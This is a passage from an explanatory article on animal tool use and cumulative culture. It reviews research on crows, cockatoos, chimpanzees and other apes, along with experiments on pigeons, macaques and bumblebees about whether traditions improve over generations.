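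This shows that crows can make something from memory, as the hypothesis requires, but not that wild crows learn pandanus designs this way. The delay between seeing the card and tearing it was short, whereas a young wild crow would have to remember its parents' tools for much longer. The two birds that failed were both juveniles, the age group that would need the skill, although card may be hard for a young bird to tear neatly. A December 2025 review, *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between*, still treats learning from others as a possible explanation for pandanus tools, but describes basic stick use as apparently common to the whole species.

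### Joining short pieces into a long one

New Caledonian crows can also join separate parts into one tool, which no dolphin or whale has been seen to do. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), von Bayern, Danel and colleagues gave eight wild-caught crows a transparent box with food inside that they could push out with a long stick. All eight got the food out on their first trial. The researchers then replaced the long sticks with pieces that were too short, some hollow and some solid, such as the barrels and plungers of small syringes.

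Four crows pushed two pieces together and used the longer tool to get the food, after handling the pieces for less than six minutes in total. They did it again when the researchers swapped the syringe barrels for drinking straws. The other four kept poking at the food with pieces that couldn't reach it.

To test whether the crows joined the pieces because they enjoyed doing it, the researchers alternated between food that needed a long tool and food that a short piece could reach. The four birds went straight to a joined tool in 79% of trials when they needed one and 29% when they didn't, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of them. Three of the birds then got even shorter pieces. One, called Mango, made tools out of three and four parts, while the other two never tried to add a third.

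A crow could also join two pieces by accident if it poked a stick into a hollow piece to look for food and the stick got stuck. Von Bayern and colleagues think this is unlikely because crows searching for food make rapid probing movements, while these birds pushed the pieces together steadily and took the result straight to the box. The researchers say they don't know what kind of thinking was involved.

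The experiment also shows that a crow can assemble a composite tool without hands, using its beak, if the parts already fit. People had made these parts to fit, so the crows never had to shape or bind anything.

### Hawaiian crows and Goffin's cockatoos

Hawaiian crows, like New Caledonian crows, make and use tools. Klump, Masuda and colleagues (2018), in *Preliminary observations of tool-processing behaviour in Hawaiian crows Corvus hawaiiensis*, report that most of the captive adults they tested used sticks to reach food without any training. Many modified their sticks, and some made tools from raw plant material. An inherited tendency is a likely reason that so many used sticks so readily, as it is in New Caledonian crows.

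Goffin's cockatoos, small parrots from the Tanimbar Islands of Indonesia, by contrast don't build nests, and for years nobody had found them using tools in the wild. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook* mentions more than 1,800 recordings of wild birds and a group of 20 wild-caught ones, none of which showed tool use. But a captive male named Figaro began cutting splinters from larch wood and using them to rake in food. *Goffin's cockatoos make the same tool type from different materials* argues that such behaviour is unlikely to come from an inherited habit, which makes these parrots useful for studying individual invention.

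Then researchers found that some wild cockatoos do make tools. *Wild Goffin's cockatoos flexibly manufacture and use tool sets* (O'Hara and colleagues, 2021) describes two wild birds, held temporarily in captivity, that repeatedly made tools to get at the seeds inside sea mangos. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a bird may use up to three tools on one fruit. There were signs that some, but not all, free-living cockatoos do this too. O'Hara and colleagues argue that a habit found in only some individuals probably began as an invention. The earlier searches also show how easily researchers can miss a rare habit.

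A bird that uses several tools in order may be looking for each one only when it needs it, rather than planning ahead. Osuna-Mascaró, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) tested this by giving captive cockatoos a task that sometimes needed one tool and sometimes two, inspired by the way some chimpanzees fish for termites. According to Vetmeduni, at least three of the birds learned to collect both tools in advance, and the birds could switch between carrying one tool and two. A bird that takes both tools before using either seems to know that the job needs both.

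In an October 2026 interview in *Island of the tool users*, accompanying Cooperrider (2026), Alice Auersperg discusses evidence that Goffin's cockatoos can learn to use tools from one another. Yet *Object manufacture based on a memorized template* notes that these cockatoos have no tool cultures in the wild. The ability to invent tools and learn from companions is evidently not enough to start a tradition, let alone one that improves.

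## What do great apes make?

The great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) are humans' closest living relatives. Chimpanzees make by far the widest range of tools, nearly all from plants. Some of their most elaborate techniques come from the Goualougo Triangle, a lowland forest in the Republic of Congo, where chimpanzees use two or more different tools, called a tool set, to reach one goal.

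### Fishing for termites underground

*The Complexity of Chimpanzee Tool-Use Behaviors* (Sanz and Morgan, 2010) and *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describe how a Goualougo chimpanzee gets termites out of an underground nest. It arrives with a long, pliable plant stem in its mouth. It takes a stout, straight stick and pushes it almost vertically into the ground, gripping it with both hands and often pressing with a foot. Then it pulls the stick out and sniffs the end to check whether the stick has reached the nest. Once the stick has, the chimpanzee draws the tip of the stem through its teeth several times to split the fibres into a brush, and feeds the stem down the narrow tunnel. The termites bite the stem, and the chimpanzee pulls it out and eats them.

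The probe can't reach the termites until the stick has made a tunnel, so the chimpanzee has to use the tools in this order. Sanz and Morgan found one exception, when termites were already leaving the nest to forage. Nests above ground are easier because the chimpanzee can usually reopen an old exit hole with a finger or a twig and then use the same kind of probe. Sometimes it turns the probe round and clears the hole with the blunt end.

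Termite-fishing sticks can fray by accident, and East African chimpanzees remove the frayed ends, according to National Geographic's *Congolese chimps modify fishing-sticks to make them even more effective tools*. The Goualougo chimpanzees fray theirs on purpose to make a brush. Sanz, Call and Morgan (2009), in *Design complexity in termite-fishing tools of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, describe a distinct set of actions that the chimpanzees use to shape the brush before they start fishing. The brush seems to help, since *Dexterity and technique in termite fishing by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes)* links it to a larger catch.

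The chimpanzees also seem to know which kind of nest they are heading for. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023), in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, reviewed about 25 hours of video from termite nests. Adults and adolescents brought 85% of their fishing probes with them but only 8 of their 38 puncturing sticks, mostly using sticks that were already at the nest. This makes sense because the probes are plant stems, which soon deteriorate, while puncturing sticks last for weeks or months. On seven occasions a chimpanzee arrived with both tools. None brought a puncturing stick to a nest above ground, where it would have been useless.

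A fixed camera can't show how far a chimpanzee has carried a tool, or whether it saw the nest before picking the stem. But if chimpanzees carried sticks around at random, it would be a strange coincidence that they never took the wrong kind to an above-ground nest.

A chimpanzee that picks up an old puncturing stick benefits from work that it or another chimpanzee did earlier, somewhat as people benefit from inherited tools. But it only uses the stick to make a hole, and the next chimpanzee to visit finds much the same tools.

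Chimpanzees take years to learn these skills. Musgrave and colleagues report that every young chimpanzee at Goualougo can catch termites with a probe by the age of 2.9 years, but that on average they don't make brush-tipped probes until 4.3. They are still learning to use tool sets in adolescence.

### Breaking into a beehive

Sanz and Morgan watched a young adult female chimpanzee break into a nest of stingless bees in a tree. She pounded it with the end of a large branch, then laid the branch down in the canopy and made a shorter one. She used the two alternately to hammer and lever the nest. She then left, returned with a thin twig, and spent the rest of the afternoon dipping out honey.

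Chimpanzees usually gather honey with less equipment, most often only the club. They also follow much less of a routine than with termites. When the order of actions was compared with random sequences, only three transitions in honey gathering consistently differed from chance, most clearly the one from one blow of the club to the next. Sanz and Morgan, who made the comparison, think the chimpanzees adapt to each hive, since hives vary a great deal. That is plausible, but a chimpanzee that simply tried one thing after another could also produce an irregular sequence.

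The number of different actions is a rough measure of how complicated each job is. Soaking up water with a wad of leaves took an average of 3.5, compared with 7.8 for getting honey and 8.5 for getting underground termites. Sanz and Morgan acknowledge that these numbers depend partly on where an observer decides that one action ends and another begins.

### Cracking nuts

Some western chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, setting a nut on a hard surface, the anvil, and hitting it with a hammer until the shell breaks. At Bossou, in Guinea, the anvil is often a loose stone, and some chimpanzees steady it with a smaller stone wedged underneath, as *Young children spontaneously invent three different types of associative tool use behaviour* mentions. Wedges are rare, according to Proffitt (2018). A chimpanzee that uses one works with four objects at once: the wedge, the anvil, the nut and the hammer.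 The chimpanzees that fish for termites at Goualougo instead use their tools one after another.

Scientific American reports that the oldest known chimpanzee tools are little more than 4,000 years old. Only the western subspecies uses stone tools. It separated from other chimpanzees perhaps half a million years ago and probably invented them after that.

Young chimpanzees at Bossou usually crack their first nuts between the ages of about three and five, and need several more years to become as efficient as adults. They have to find suitable stones, keep the nut from rolling away and strike it accurately. Braun, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) describe this learning as both individual and social in *Stone selection by wild chimpanzees shares patterns with Oldowan hominins*, though researchers disagree about whether a chimpanzee has to copy the technique. Mathieu Malherbe and colleagues observed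 70 wild chimpanzees and found that they can still learn techniques for using other tools as adults, according to Neuroscience News' *Chimps' Lifelong Learning Sheds Light on Tool Use Evolution*.

### Choosing plants and stones

A termite probe has to bend because the tunnels inside a mound twist. In *Engineering skills in the manufacture of tools by wild chimpanzees* (2025), Pascual-Garrido, Carvalho and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees at Gombe, Tanzania, choose plants that make flexible probes.

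A chimpanzee can get a flexible probe by choosing either a thinner stem or a less stiff material. A stem's resistance to bending is its flexural rigidity, *EI*, where *E* is the stiffness of the material and *I* depends on the size and shape of the cross-section. For a round stem of radius *R*, *I* equals π*R*⁴/4, so a stem twice as thick is 16 times as rigid.

The researchers cut 544 samples from 194 plants around nine termite mounds and bent them in a portable testing machine. Samples from species that the chimpanzees use were 51% less rigid than samples from species they ignore, and a clear difference remained after the researchers allowed for size and shape. Among the species the chimpanzees use, plants with scars where chimpanzees had removed material were also more flexible than plants without scars. This may be partly because of the damage itself, if damaged plants grow young, flexible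 shoots.

Bark was one of the most flexible materials, so even a fairly wide strip of it can bend easily. The extra width may give termites more to bite.

Pascual-Garrido and colleagues tested fresh plant samples instead of the chimpanzees' own tools, and did not measure whether flexible probes catch more termites. They also collected the samples between June and August, but the chimpanzees fish for termites mostly from October to December. That would matter if some plant species change more than others with the seasons. However, chimpanzees at Gombe make some of their probes from *Grewia* shrubs, and chimpanzees more than 5,000 km away in Senegal use shrubs of the same genus. A tradition is unlikely to have spread that far, so the shrubs are probably just well suited to making probes.

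Stones are harder to judge by eye. Braun and colleagues brought rocks from East Africa to Bossou and laid them out where the chimpanzees crack nuts. The chimpanzees had never seen these kinds of rock and could not tell their hardness from their colour. In six sessions the chimpanzees could choose between dacite, the hardest of the rocks, and carbonatite, the softest. In another nine sessions the researchers added granite and phonolite, whose hardness is in between. The chimpanzees chose harder stones for hammers and softer ones for anvils.

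Adults seem to have learned about the stones by trying them, while juveniles often reused the ones adults had picked. A young chimpanzee can therefore get a good hammer without knowing why it is good. An adult doesn't need to understand much about the reasons either, if it has noticed which stones work.

Musgrave and colleagues cite research showing that chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast prefer heavy hammers when the anvil is close and lighter ones when it is farther away, even if they can't yet see the anvil.

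### Different communities, different tools

No chimpanzee community uses every technique known in the species. Researchers have found leaf sponges almost everywhere they have looked, but chimpanzees seem to pound beehives with clubs only in the Congo Basin. Hernandez-Aguilar (2026), in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, describes another mix of habits at Dindefelo, in Senegal, where mothers sometimes let their young take their tools. At Comoé, in Ivory Coast, chimpanzees drink with brush-tipped sticks, and *Fluid dipping technology of chimpanzees in Comoé National Park, Ivory Coast* suggests that they adapted the technique from collecting honey. Savanna chimpanzees in Senegal hunt with spears, which are sharpened sticks with no separate point. Jill Pruetz has spent 25 years with these chimpanzees, and her work is the subject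 of Hillviews' *Jill Pruetz's 25-year exploration of African savanna chimps* (2026).

| Site | Some of the techniques chimpanzees use there |
|---|---|
| Goualougo, Republic of Congo | Puncturing sticks and brush-tipped probes for termites; clubs, levers and dipsticks for honey |
| Gombe, Tanzania | A single probe for termites in above-ground mounds |
| Bossou, Guinea | Loose stone hammers and anvils for oil-palm nuts; sticks to retrieve leaf sponges from tree holes |
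| Comoé, Ivory Coast | Brush-tipped sticks for water and honey |
| Fongoli, Senegal | One-piece spears for hunting small primates |
| Dindefelo, Senegal | Tools for fishing out algae and termites and for dipping for ants |

Dindefelo's chimpanzees also pound baobab fruit against fixed anvils, but like the thrush with its snail, they hold the food and not the stone.

Some of this variation must come from the surroundings, since a chimpanzee can't crack nuts where there are none. Comparing neighbouring groups is therefore a better test of tradition. *Cultural variation between neighbouring communities of chimpanzees at Gombe, Tanzania* compares termite probes from two communities in the same park, which covers only 35 square kilometres. Probes from the Kasekela community averaged 28.1 cm long and 1.9 mm wide, and were most often made of bark. Those from the Mitumba community averaged 23.5 cm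 long and 1.4 mm wide, and 83% were twigs. The two communities are unlikely to face very different climates, although the plants and termites around individual mounds could still differ.

Communities can also use different methods for the same kind of food. *Patterns of Technical Variation in Chimpanzee Termite Fishing Behavior* describes the Ganga community in Cameroon, which fishes at underground nests too. Ganga chimpanzees typically sit down, shorten the probe as they go and use the other hand or wrist to help pull it out. Goualougo chimpanzees also sit and use the other hand, but they use a two-handed puncturing stick as well. If Ganga's termites live closer to the surface, the chimpanzees there may not need one.

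Researchers are still finding tool users in places they had hardly studied. On 18 November 2026, the Wildlife Conservation Society announced in *Scientists Discover Chimpanzee Tool Use Farther South in Africa Than Ever* that chimpanzees in Tanzania's Loasi Forest Reserve use grass and bark to get termites out of mounds. Loasi is near the southern edge of the species' range, about 230 km beyond the previous southern limit of known chimpanzee tool use. The technique was already known from elsewhere in Tanzania, so the discovery mainly extends the area where chimpanzees are known to use tools.

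### Orangutans, bonobos and gorillas

Orangutans live in the forests of Sumatra and Borneo and spend most of their time in trees. Their best-known tool is a short twig for getting the seeds out of *Neesia* fruit. The seeds are fatty and packed among irritating hairs inside a tough, woody husk. In some Sumatran swamp forests, an orangutan waits for the husk to start splitting, breaks off a twig and strips the bark. It holds one end in its mouth, pushes the other into the crack, scrapes away the hairs and works the seeds loose.

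Carel van Schaik and Cheryl Knott reported in 2001 that orangutans at a site in Borneo eat *Neesia* fruit without tools. So do some orangutans in Sumatra, across a large river from others that use tools to eat it. Having the fruit evidently isn't enough for orangutans to develop the technique. If they learn it from each other, a river would stop it from spreading.

Orangutans, like dolphins, probably leave few old tools where their young can practise with them, because the twigs orangutans drop fall to the forest floor. Musgrave and colleagues make a similar point about the tools chimpanzees use in trees to get honey and water.

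Wild bonobos mostly use tools for purposes other than getting food. For example, they drag branches in displays and cover themselves with leafy twigs in the rain. Wild gorillas use tools even less. In one of the few known cases, a gorilla used a stick to test the depth of water.

In captivity, bonobos and gorillas readily use tools to reach food. Pascual-Garrido and colleagues mention experiments in which captive bonobos, gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans picked tools of suitable rigidity. Wild bonobos and gorillas therefore don't seem to lack the ability.

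Gorillas may have little need for tools because they eat a lot of leaves and stems and are strong enough to break open many insect nests by hand. Bonobos are harder to explain. In 2015, Kathelijne Koops and colleagues compared bonobos at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with chimpanzees at Kalinzu, in Uganda. The bonobos did not seem to have fewer opportunities to use tools or to learn from others, but young chimpanzees handled objects and played with them more. Bonobos may therefore be less drawn to objects from an early age.

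Captivity could make up for a lack of both need and interest. A captive ape has plenty of spare time, objects within reach and people to watch, and an experimenter may put food where only a tool can reach it.

### How chimpanzees compare with crows

Chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows are often rivals for second place behind humans, and the University of Oxford has ranked them equal. The primatologist William McGrew made a more systematic comparison in *Is primate tool use special?* (2013). McGrew concentrated on what the animals regularly do in the wild, and used four measures of their material culture:

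- the kinds of tools they use in combination, such as a puncturing stick and a probe
- the ways they make tools, such as detaching a stem or fraying its tip
- the ways they use tools, such as probing or pounding
- the functions their tools serve, such as getting food or grooming

Chimpanzees showed more variety on all four. The gap was especially clear in ways of using tools, and reasons for using them, that go beyond getting at hidden food. McGrew cautioned that the result wasn't conclusive without more fieldwork on crows. By 2013 researchers had been watching chimpanzees at Gombe for about half a century, but Gavin Hunt had described the crows' hooked tools only 17 years earlier.

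The comparison may also favour chimpanzees for reasons unrelated to ability. They live in many habitats across Africa, whereas the crows live on a few islands, and hands allow more kinds of action than a beak. Variety also doesn't imply craftsmanship, since a crow may put more care into sculpting a hook than a chimpanzee puts into a club.

Still, one bird comes close enough to the great apes in toolmaking to be worth comparing with them, so an animal doesn't have to be closely related to humans to make elaborate tools. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, while the last common ancestor of humans and birds lived about 310 million years ago.

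Brain size predicts tool use better than relatedness to humans does, but still not very well. Among both birds and primates, tool use tends to go with larger brains. A crow's brain weighs only about 8 grams, compared with nearly 400 for a chimpanzee's, though the two are similar in size after adjusting for body size. Gorillas have larger brains than chimpanzees but make far fewer tools. Adjusting for body size helps with gorillas, but not with dolphins, whose brains are large by either measure. Neither predictor explains bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are and have brains of similar size, yet rarely use tools to get food in the wild.

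## Do animal tools improve over generations?

Many animals have traditions, but they don't necessarily improve. In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that only humans keep improving what they inherit. He compared human culture to a ratchet, a toothed device that turns one way and doesn't slip back. Someone invents a crude tool and others adopt it, perhaps without changing it for generations. Then somebody improves it, others adopt the improvement, and the process repeats.

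The teeth of the ratchet stand for accurate social learning, which keeps a group from losing one improvement before anyone adds the next. In *Human cumulative culture*, Dean, Vale and colleagues (2013) also distinguish improving a habit from adding new ones. A group of monkeys can learn to eat ten more kinds of plant without necessarily improving any of its habits.

### Core and extended criteria

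Researchers have defined cumulative culture in so many ways that they often talk past each other. To sort this out, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, proposed four core criteria:

1. An animal changes a behaviour or comes up with a new one.
2. Others acquire it through social learning.
3. It improves performance, for example by getting more food for the same effort.
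4. The first three steps happen repeatedly, so that performance keeps improving.

Meerkats do not meet the fourth criterion. Their pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters had introduced, but the tradition did not develop further. Human first names do not meet the third criterion, because they spread and change without getting better.

Much of human technology also meets some or all of five extended criteria:

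- **Functional dependence:** one technique requires another, as calculus requires arithmetic.
- **Diversification:** one line of development splits, as with the bow and the spear-thrower.
- **Recombination:** people combine techniques from different lines.
- **Exaptation:** an invention takes on a new job. Shipbuilders, for example, hung rudders on iron hinges first made for castle and cathedral doors.
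- **Niche construction:** an invention creates new problems worth solving, as the car did for makers of rubber tyres.

Some researchers apply a stricter test, requiring a result that no individual could invent alone. According to *Cumulative culture in nonhumans*, Dean and colleagues used this test and also required direct evidence of growing complexity, and no animal they reviewed passed. Mesoudi and Thornton see the stricter test as a consequence of the extended criteria. They also point out that nobody can properly test people this way, since it would mean depriving someone of all culture for a lifetime to see what they invented.

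### Three designs of crow tool

In 2003 Gavin Hunt and Russell Gray argued that the pandanus tools of New Caledonian crows have a cumulative history, with the wide, narrow and stepped designs all coming from a single original. This would be a ratchet if crows started with a plain strip and later birds found better shapes and passed them on.

The evidence comes from the gaps that crows leave in leaves when they cut out tools. *Population Genetic Structure and Colonisation History of the Tool-Using New Caledonian Crow* describes this record as unique, but it goes back only several years. Researchers can therefore map where crows make each design today, but they can't tell whether one design developed from another.

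Social learning probably plays some part in crows' use of pandanus tools. Young crows that take up these tools have at least one parent that uses them, according to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*. It is harder to establish that the tools have improved. The stepped shape looks like a better design, but the gap left in a leaf where a crow cut out a tool doesn't show how much food the tool brought in.

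Local people say that crows were brought to the island of Maré from the main island around 1900. Crows on Maré make the wide design, so about a century apparently wasn't enough for them to develop it into a stepped one. But a century is short for a process like this, and the birds brought over may not have included any that made stepped tools.

The crows might meet one of the extended criteria, diversification, more clearly than the core requirement of repeated improvement. Jelbert and colleagues say there is minimal evidence of accumulated improvement in any animal tradition.

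### Tracing chimpanzee tool sets through genes

The primatologist Christophe Boesch has argued, from more than 30 years of fieldwork, that several chimpanzee techniques have built up over time, including nut cracking, honey gathering and fishing for termites underground. He compared sites and suggested that chimpanzees had added local refinements to more widely shared skills. The weakness of this argument, as *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out, is that it infers the history without documenting it.

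Wooden tools rot, so *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) uses DNA to look for traces of the history of chimpanzee tool use. Female chimpanzees usually move to another community when they mature, taking their genes and skills with them, while males stay.

According to Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation*, the team had genetic data on 240 chimpanzees from 35 communities, covering all four subspecies. Stretches of DNA inherited from a common ancestor break into smaller pieces over the generations, so the researchers could use them to trace links between communities over the past 5,000 years. Using genetic variants found in some groups but rare in others, they traced links back 15,000 years. They then compared these links with the distribution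 of 15 foraging behaviours, which they had sorted by whether they needed no tool, a single tool or a tool set.

Tool sets were distributed among chimpanzee communities in a way that matched the genetic links between them, but the simplest behaviours were not. Some communities had a full tool set while others had only a simpler version, mostly its components, and genetic evidence suggested that females had once moved between these communities too. The University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* presents this as a sign that chimpanzees built the tool sets by adding to or modifying simpler techniques.

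The reasoning is sound but limited. If tool sets were easy to invent, chimpanzees of any ancestry should have them wherever there is suitable food. Tool sets follow ancestry instead, which suggests that chimpanzees seldom invent them and mostly get them from other chimpanzees.

But genes can show only that females moved, not what they knew or which technique came first. A community that has only a fishing probe may preserve the original technique, or it may once have had a puncturing stick too and lost it. Even if the tool set came later, one inventive chimpanzee could have added everything at once, which would be a single improvement rather than a ratchet.

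Related chimpanzees also tend to live near each other, among similar plants and insects, and may share inherited tendencies. Similar surroundings are probably not the whole explanation, because they should affect simple behaviours too. But tool sets are uncommon and occur in clusters, so their distribution could match a map of genetic relatedness for more than one reason.

Thomas Morgan, an anthropologist who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that this was "the best evidence yet" that wild chimpanzee traditions have evolved cumulatively. Gunasekaram and colleagues describe chimpanzee cumulative culture as "incipient". Andrea Migliano, a senior author, thinks that chimpanzees' strict hierarchies, limited migration and lack of speech restrict how much culture they can accumulate.

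### Pigeons that find shorter routes

Outside tool use, researchers have directly observed a habit changing over several decades among Japanese macaques, as Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) recount in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. In 1953 a young female called Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream and wiping off the sand. Within a decade macaques were washing them in the sea between bites, possibly for the flavour. By the 1980s some were digging pools in secluded spots, where others couldn't see them and steal the food. The habit clearly changed, but it's less clear that each version was better than the last, because a hidden pool protects a potato from thieves without getting it any cleaner.

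Homing pigeons are a cleaner test, because a shorter route home is plainly an improvement. Sasaki and Biro (2017), in *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, released pigeons 8.6 km from home. One bird made 12 flights alone, then 12 more with a partner that didn't know the route. A new bird then replaced the first, and the more experienced bird continued to be replaced in this way until the chain had five "generations". They ran ten such chains. For comparison, single birds and unchanging pairs also made 60 flights.

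The single birds and unchanging pairs stopped improving after about 13 flights. In the chains, performance dropped each time a new bird joined but then recovered, usually to a higher level than before. By the fifth generation the routes were 1.2 km shorter than in the first, and 0.87 km shorter than those of the unchanging pairs. Routes within each chain also stayed recognisably similar for up to three generations, so the birds were passing on information about the route.

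Mesoudi and Thornton found only two animal studies with evidence for all four core criteria: this pigeon study and one on zebra finch song. But a pigeon's route can't get better than a straight line, and it doesn't become more complex.

Dalmaijer (2024), in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, showed that this kind of improvement requires little thinking. The simulated birds chose each heading by mixing four tendencies: to go towards home, to stay near a partner, to follow remembered landmarks and to keep flying in the same direction. They never judged whether a route was good. An experienced bird tended to repeat the detours it remembered. A newcomer had no remembered route, so it was more likely to veer towards home, pulling its partner with it. The newcomer then memorised the slightly straighter route that resulted.

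When Dalmaijer removed the sense of direction, the attraction to a partner or the memory from the model, the gains between generations almost disappeared. The settings that best matched real pigeons did not give the most improvement, so the model probably leaves something out. Dalmaijer doubts that following another bird is social learning in the usual sense, and prefers to call the result "cumulative route improvements". If that is right, animals can come very close to meeting the core criteria with almost no understanding.

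| Case | Change in behaviour | Social learning | Improvement | Repeated improvement | Extended criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandanus tools | Yes | Probable | Plausible | Inferred | Perhaps diversification |
| Chimpanzee tool sets | Yes | Probable | Yes, for underground nests | Inferred | Perhaps functional dependence |
| Macaques washing potatoes | Observed | Probable | Uncertain | Uncertain | None clear |
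| Homing pigeons | Measured | Yes, if following counts | Measured | Measured, up to a straight line | None |

Mesoudi and Thornton concluded in 2018 that no animal had shown any of the extended criteria. Chimpanzee tool sets look like the best candidate, since a chimpanzee can't use a probe to reach underground termites until it has opened a tunnel with another tool. But tool sets would count only if chimpanzees learned the steps from each other, and some researchers doubt that chimpanzees copy techniques at all.

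### Could each animal work it out alone?

Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Tomasello proposed in 2009 that apes' traditions consist of latent solutions, techniques that an individual could work out without copying how others do them. A young chimpanzee that sees its mother fishing for termites may learn that mounds are worth visiting and that stems are interesting, then work out the technique for itself. It ends up fishing much as its mother does because it has the same kind of body and faces the same problem. Bandini and Tennie call this "socially mediated reinnovation".

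If each animal works out techniques for itself instead of copying them, every generation starts again, and no technique can go beyond what one animal can discover in its lifetime. Neighbouring groups could still have different habits, because animals that often see others at termite mounds are more likely to try fishing for termites.

The main evidence comes from captive apes that reinvent wild techniques. In each of two groups, for example, one chimpanzee worked out how to scoop algae the way wild chimpanzees do, without ever having seen them do it. Bandini and Tennie also list an experiment relevant to the genetic study, in which six chimpanzees used a rigid tool and a flexible one on an artificial termite mound. Few attempts worked, and most didn't involve both tools, but the experiment shows that chimpanzees can at least come up with the idea of a tool set without copying it.

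However, an animal that *can* reinvent a technique may still have learned it from others. People learn many things from each other that they could easily have worked out for themselves.

### The dispute over nut cracking

Nut cracking should be a good test, because it is difficult and only some chimpanzees do it. *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?* notes that it is also missing from parts of East and Central Africa that have the necessary nuts, stones and anvils.

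Kathelijne Koops and colleagues took stones and nuts to a wild chimpanzee community that didn't crack nuts. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) summarises the experiments, which ran for more than a year at two sites. About 20 chimpanzees made roughly 100 visits. They found stones, whole nuts and nuts that were already open, but none cracked a nut. Koops and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees must copy the technique from others, and that it may therefore be a product of cumulative culture.

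Tennie and Call objected that many of the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts. Some might not even have been willing to eat the open ones, and an animal that doesn't want the reward can't show whether it is able to earn it. The experiments also had no skilled chimpanzee for the others to watch, so they couldn't show that copying would have helped.

Experiments in captivity haven't settled the matter. In *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, none of the animals cracked a nut with a tool. In an earlier experiment, a chimpanzee named Mawa did, but so quickly that the researchers assumed it had cracked nuts before. There may be another population of nut crackers in Cameroon, far from the known ones in West Africa, which would suggest that chimpanzees invented the technique twice. But the evidence for this population is limited to sounds,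 and tools that people might have left behind.

Chimpanzees were already cracking nuts about 4,300 years ago, and they still use stones they haven't shaped. If they have passed the technique on ever since, the tools have gone well over a hundred generations without obvious improvement. Chimpanzees may have become better at choosing stones or placing nuts, but that would be much harder to detect from excavated remains.

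### Building on what others have learned

In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave a three-stage puzzle box to groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward. The more advanced solutions spread among the children, but not among the chimpanzees or capuchins. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the children also imitated, taught and shared a lot, which the other animals didn't.

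Dean and colleagues proposed that these abilities together make cumulative culture possible. The result fits that proposal, but the experiment can't show which of them matter, because the children had all of them, along with language and several years' experience of human-made objects.

Chimpanzees may also be reluctant to give up a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way of getting a token out of a puzzle box and then saw another chimpanzee use an easier one. Only a small minority switched. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those that had watched a skilled chimpanzee did switch, and most of these later combined parts of what they had learned. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022), most children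 aged three to five switched after seeing the better method. A group that keeps its old method for as long as it works will rarely benefit from a better one, even if all its members could learn it.

### Learning what nobody found alone

Two experiments published on 6 March 2024 tested the claim about latent solutions more directly. In each, researchers first checked whether animals could solve a problem without help, then let them watch another animal that already knew how to solve it.

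Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. No chimpanzee managed this in three months, with about 75 balls lying around the box. The boxes then stayed in place for another eight months, with less supervision, and nobody found a ball inside one.

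The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Over two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned the trick, all after seeing it done at least nine times. Rachel learned after nine observations and then solved the box 926 times, whereas Renate saw 406 successes and never solved it. In the statistical analysis, watching others explained who learned when much better than individual discovery did. Call, one of the three researchers who had proposed latent solutions, co-authored the study.

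Thieves stole most of the video from the first three months, but the boxes contained no balls, which is good evidence that no chimpanzee had succeeded. It is less certain whether the learners copied the sequence they watched, or learned only that the balls and the drawer mattered and worked out the rest. Van Leeuwen and colleagues say it will take further experiments to tell.

Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a simpler box with a similar difficulty. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. But 5 of 15 bees that foraged alongside a trained demonstrator learned to open the box.

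All five bees that learned the task had demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned it. Bees often followed close behind their demonstrators, so a learner may have made much the same movement without having to understand or imitate it. Bridges and colleagues accept that "one bee in a million" might solve the box alone, but a bumblebee typically forages for only about eight days, which leaves little time for trial and error.

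Both experiments make it harder to argue that animals can only learn from each other what they could have found by themselves. They also show that being able to learn more than that from others isn't enough for a culture to build up over generations. Bumblebee colonies in temperate regions die out each year, leaving young queens that have had little chance to learn from experienced workers.

In both experiments, people had to teach the technique to the first animal. The chimpanzees needed eight training sessions, with hints, and the bees needed a temporary reward under the blue tab. The animals could learn a technique they could not invent, but in the wild one of them would have to invent it first. A cultural ratchet avoids this problem because each step is small enough for an individual to find. Neither experiment tested whether any learner would improve on the technique it was shown.

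### Handing over a tool

Teaching can help a difficult technique survive. Researchers usually say an animal is teaching if it does something in a learner's presence that helps the learner but leaves the animal itself worse off, or at least no better off. Musgrave, Morgan and colleagues (2016) found in *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees* that chimpanzees at Goualougo meet this standard when they hand over their termite probes.

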